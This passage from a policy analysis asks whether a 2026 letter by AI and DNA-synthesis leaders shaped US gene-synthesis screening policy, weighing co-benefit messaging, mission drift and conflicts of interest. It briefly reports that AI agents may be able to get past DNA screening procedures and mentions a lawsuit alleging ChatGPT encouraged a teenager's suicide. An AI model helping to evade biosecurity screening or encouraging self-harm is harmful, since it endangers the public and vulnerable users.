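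IFP also quickly used the letter to support its other work. On 4 June it published Sentinel's essay with a summary that described the previous evening's letter as "a rare moment of consensus". The agreement was real, but it did not independently confirm the essay's conclusions, because IFP had organised the letter and two of Sentinel's co-founders had signed it.

### What readers took from the letter

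The warning about AI spread instead of the carefully neutral sentence. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* quoted the warning in full and reported that the chief executives had cited evidence that AI systems "are eroding" the old barriers. The signatories had described only a real possibility that these barriers would erode, and had called the present evidence mixed.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia quoted the signatories' warning, part of the same sentence, in a 24 June letter to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Ossoff named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI, but none of the DNA companies. He asked whether the science office had replaced the 2024 screening framework, which President Trump had ordered it to do more than 400 days earlier, and requested an answer by 17 July.

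The co-benefit argument seems to have helped the organisers collect signatures, while the fear of AI helped them get attention. Using both may be effective, but it could also weaken support for screening later. If trials showed that AI gave attackers little help, politicians who had heard only the warning about AI might conclude that screening was unnecessary, even though the signatories had said that the case for it did not depend on AI.

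### What followed in Washington

Congress had shown interest in screening well before the letter. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on it from 2006 to 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022. In April 2024, five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress urged the White House to act, according to a January 2026 campaign sheet by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their Senate bill in January 2026. By February, Franz (2026) described screening as one of the rare points of agreement between the parties in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

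The House passed a screening bill on 20 July, seven weeks after the letter, but the bill was much weaker than the signatories wanted. H.R. 3029, introduced in April 2025, would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to study screening methods and convene companies, universities and nonprofits to agree on good practice. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The bill authorises $5 million a year for five years, from money already authorised for NIST. The floor debate in the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) does not mention the letter.

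The White House issued NSTM-6, its screening policy for federally funded research, on 5 November. The table compares both measures with what the signatories had asked for.

| Demand in the letter | H.R. 3029, as the House passed it | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screening of DNA orders | No; research and voluntary standards | Only for federally funded buyers |
| Screening by makers of synthesis machines | No | Yes, within the same limit |
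| Checks on customers | No | Yes, within the same limit |
| Records of orders | No | Yes, for at least eight years |
| A federal mandate in law | No | No; a later president could revise it |

NSTM-6 contains most of the technical demands but not the legal demand. NTI notes that the policy is supposed to encourage screening of all orders but includes no way to enforce this.

The letter's influence on NSTM-6 was probably modest. Trump had ordered the policy 13 months before the letter, and its deadline was already ten months past. The letter added some pressure, at least through Ossoff's questions, and may have hastened publication. But the White House took another five months to publish the policy and did not extend the requirement to private buyers. The day after publication, Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio celebrated the policy and thanked champions inside and outside government, but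 they did not mention the letter, which two of Sentinel's co-founders had signed.

The letter is more likely to have influenced the House bill for wider screening, H.R. 10197. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, nearly three months after the letter, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Mint also reports that policy advocates called the signatories' support a significant factor in the Senate bill's prospects. Advocates have an interest in believing this, though, and a House version might well have followed the Senate's anyway. In mid-November NTI was hoping for a combined law early in the next Congress, so the signatories seemed likely to miss their goal of passage in the current session.

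The letter is therefore good evidence that the co-benefit argument can create a coalition, but weak evidence that the coalition changed policy. Its largest effect may come later, if undecided members of Congress learn from it that no major AI company and few DNA companies will fight the bills.

### Do co-benefit messages persuade the public?

Climate researchers have studied a similar question for longer, because many people who doubt climate change might still welcome cleaner air or new jobs. The results of two 2016 studies in *Nature Climate Change* seem to conflict.

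Paul Bain and colleagues asked 6,196 people in 24 countries how acting on climate change would affect society, and how willing they were to take political, personal or financial action themselves. People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act. These beliefs predicted willingness to act about as well as thinking climate change was important, and did so even among people who weren't convinced it was real. Less pollution and disease, the benefit closest to what most resilience measures offer, was a weaker motive than either.

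Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath randomly assigned people to read different justifications for cutting emissions. In two experiments with 1,675 participants in total, arguments about health, about technology and jobs, or about community did not clearly raise support more than the usual argument about climate risk did. They concluded that simply reframing climate policy was unlikely to raise support for it.

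The results conflict less than they seem to. Bain and colleagues measured what people already believed, and some participants may have believed in the co-benefits because they already wanted action. Bernauer and McGrath tested whether a short text could change people's support, which is closer to what a campaign does, but their experiments were fairly small. If each had divided its participants among four messages, a group would have had about 210 people, enough to reliably detect a difference on a yes-or-no question only if it was about 14 percentage points or more. A campaign could be worthwhile with a much smaller effect. A single text is also a weak test of an argument that people may hear for years from sources they trust.

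Less is known about messages on AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counters the worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday problems. The experiments don't show whether people would pay more for respirators if a campaign presented them as protection against influenza, an AI-made pathogen, or both.

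None of these experiments closely resembles the June letter. Members of Congress could see who had signed it as well as read its argument, and the support of companies that might have opposed a law may have mattered more to them than the wording.

### Signs of mission drift

Mission drift happens when an organisation gradually replaces its original aim with one that is more popular or easier to fund. Co-benefits make this a particular danger for groups that care about AI risk, because a school or health department may like the everyday part of a programme and have little interest in the rest. Outsiders can detect drift by looking at where the money goes, what the staff work on, and which demands remain in the final text.

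Spending is the easiest sign to misread, because AI-specific work can receive more money even as its share of the budget falls. If a group spends all of its $50 million budget on AI-specific work, and broader appeals then raise the budget to $200 million, that work could fall to 40% of spending but still grow to $80 million. A falling share is a warning, but broader appeals have set back AI-specific work only if its funding also falls, or if the extra money would have gone to it anyway.

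In DNA screening, the demands that survived show little sign that concern about AI has faded. H.R. 3029 directs NIST to consider the risks of using AI to engineer biology. Mandatory requirements were much easier to lose. A House majority accepted research and voluntary standards, and the Republican who managed the debate assured members that the bill created no new regulatory regime. 王 reports a related worry from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, that the new White House policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other ways of making dangerous pathogens.

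Sentinel Bio's staffing suggests the same. It hired Tessa Alexanian, who had built a free screening tool, to run its DNA programme, and it has started another programme on other routes to a weapon, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues report that AI agents may now be able to get past many existing screening procedures, and they are responding with new screening methods. They also write that Sentinel might one day give screening a lower priority, which an organisation that had drifted towards screening for its own sake would be unlikely to say. The real test will come only if screening becomes less useful, because by then Sentinel will have staff and a reputation to protect.

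The OpenAI Foundation is harder to assess. Zaremba's announcement did not name the recipients of the $130 million or divide it among the four areas, though he promised to publish the grants soon. The Foundation expected to spend more than $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year. If that includes the $130 million, resilience makes up at most 13% of the total. Its longer-term $25 billion pledge covers both AI resilience and research on curing disease, so the Foundation could keep the pledge while spending very little on resilience.

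Young people's use of AI fits least well with the other areas. Biological and cyber defence have co-benefits in disasters without AI, and model safety addresses the danger of losing control. Research on how chatbots affect children instead addresses everyday harm from AI, and is popular with parents and politicians. A critic could see funding it as a first step away from work on catastrophic risk. If all four areas received equal shares, this one would receive about $33 million, enough to buy more than 650,000 elastomeric respirators at $50 each.

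In the Foundation's defence, Zaremba says it chose areas that combine large near-term risks with immediate impact. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend, and that the organisation now considers alignment only one part of the problem. On this reading, the wider programme corrects an earlier view that was too narrow. Research on chatbots and children could also help people who worry about AI's power to persuade, which is one of the weak points in Buterin's case for defence. The published grants should make it easier to choose between these readings by showing whether the share for young people stays small and steady or grows each year while biological defence shrinks.

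### Who gains from the recommendations

Several of the people who recommend these measures also have a stake in them. After a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI. The Foundation can give away more as the company becomes more valuable, so it profits from the technology whose risks it pays to reduce. OpenAI also has a direct interest in research on young people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Zaremba calls for independent research on young people, but researchers who depend on the Foundation for their next grant may hesitate to publish results that harm OpenAI.

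Advice and funding overlap elsewhere too. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, and its staff wrote the strategy that describes screening as the most promising place to intervene. Zaremba and Jacob Trefethen, who runs the Foundation's life sciences programme, both signed the June letter under their Foundation titles. FAI discloses these affiliations in its list.

Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with fewer than 50 full-time specialists, and they don't make the advice wrong. But when a funder, its grantees and its co-signatories all reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected experts.

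### Does resilience crowd out limits on AI?

People who want to slow or restrict AI development have a more basic objection. They fear governments will treat masks and DNA checks as a substitute for rules on AI companies. The June letter gives that fear some support. In it, five people who lead AI work at major developers warned that AI might help people make biological weapons. The duties they proposed would fall on the companies that make DNA and synthesis machines, so signing placed almost no burden on the AI companies.

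Part of the industry has also fought limits on developers. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and he also sponsors the New York DNA screening bill in Mehta and Hopkins's list. Brockman did not sign the June letter, and signatories such as Anthropic, which endorsed California's law on advanced AI in 2025, have accepted some regulation. A company's support for resilience is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept limits on itself.

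The usual reply is that people can support resilience without agreeing on forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan think drastic restrictions would do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, so they would never have joined a campaign for a pause. A coalition for screening can gain their support while others still ask for more. This reply is persuasive if attention and political effort are plentiful. But if Congress will pass only one law on AI and biology in a decade, a narrow law could take the place of a stronger one.

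Climate experiments give mixed evidence on such crowding out. In 2015 Amanda Carrico and colleagues found that learning about adaptation to climate change did not reduce people's support for cutting emissions. But in 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose to enrol households in green energy by default, a small, painless measure. The results may differ because the green energy measure seemed to offer a way to avoid the costly tax. When the researchers told participants how little the measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, support for the tax no longer fell, and people still liked the green energy measure.

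That result suggests that advocates of resilience can take an easy precaution by stating plainly what a measure can't do. Buterin did this in 2025 when he proposed a pause in case defences were not ready. The June letter described screening as one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures available, but did not mention the dangers from AI that screening wouldn't address.
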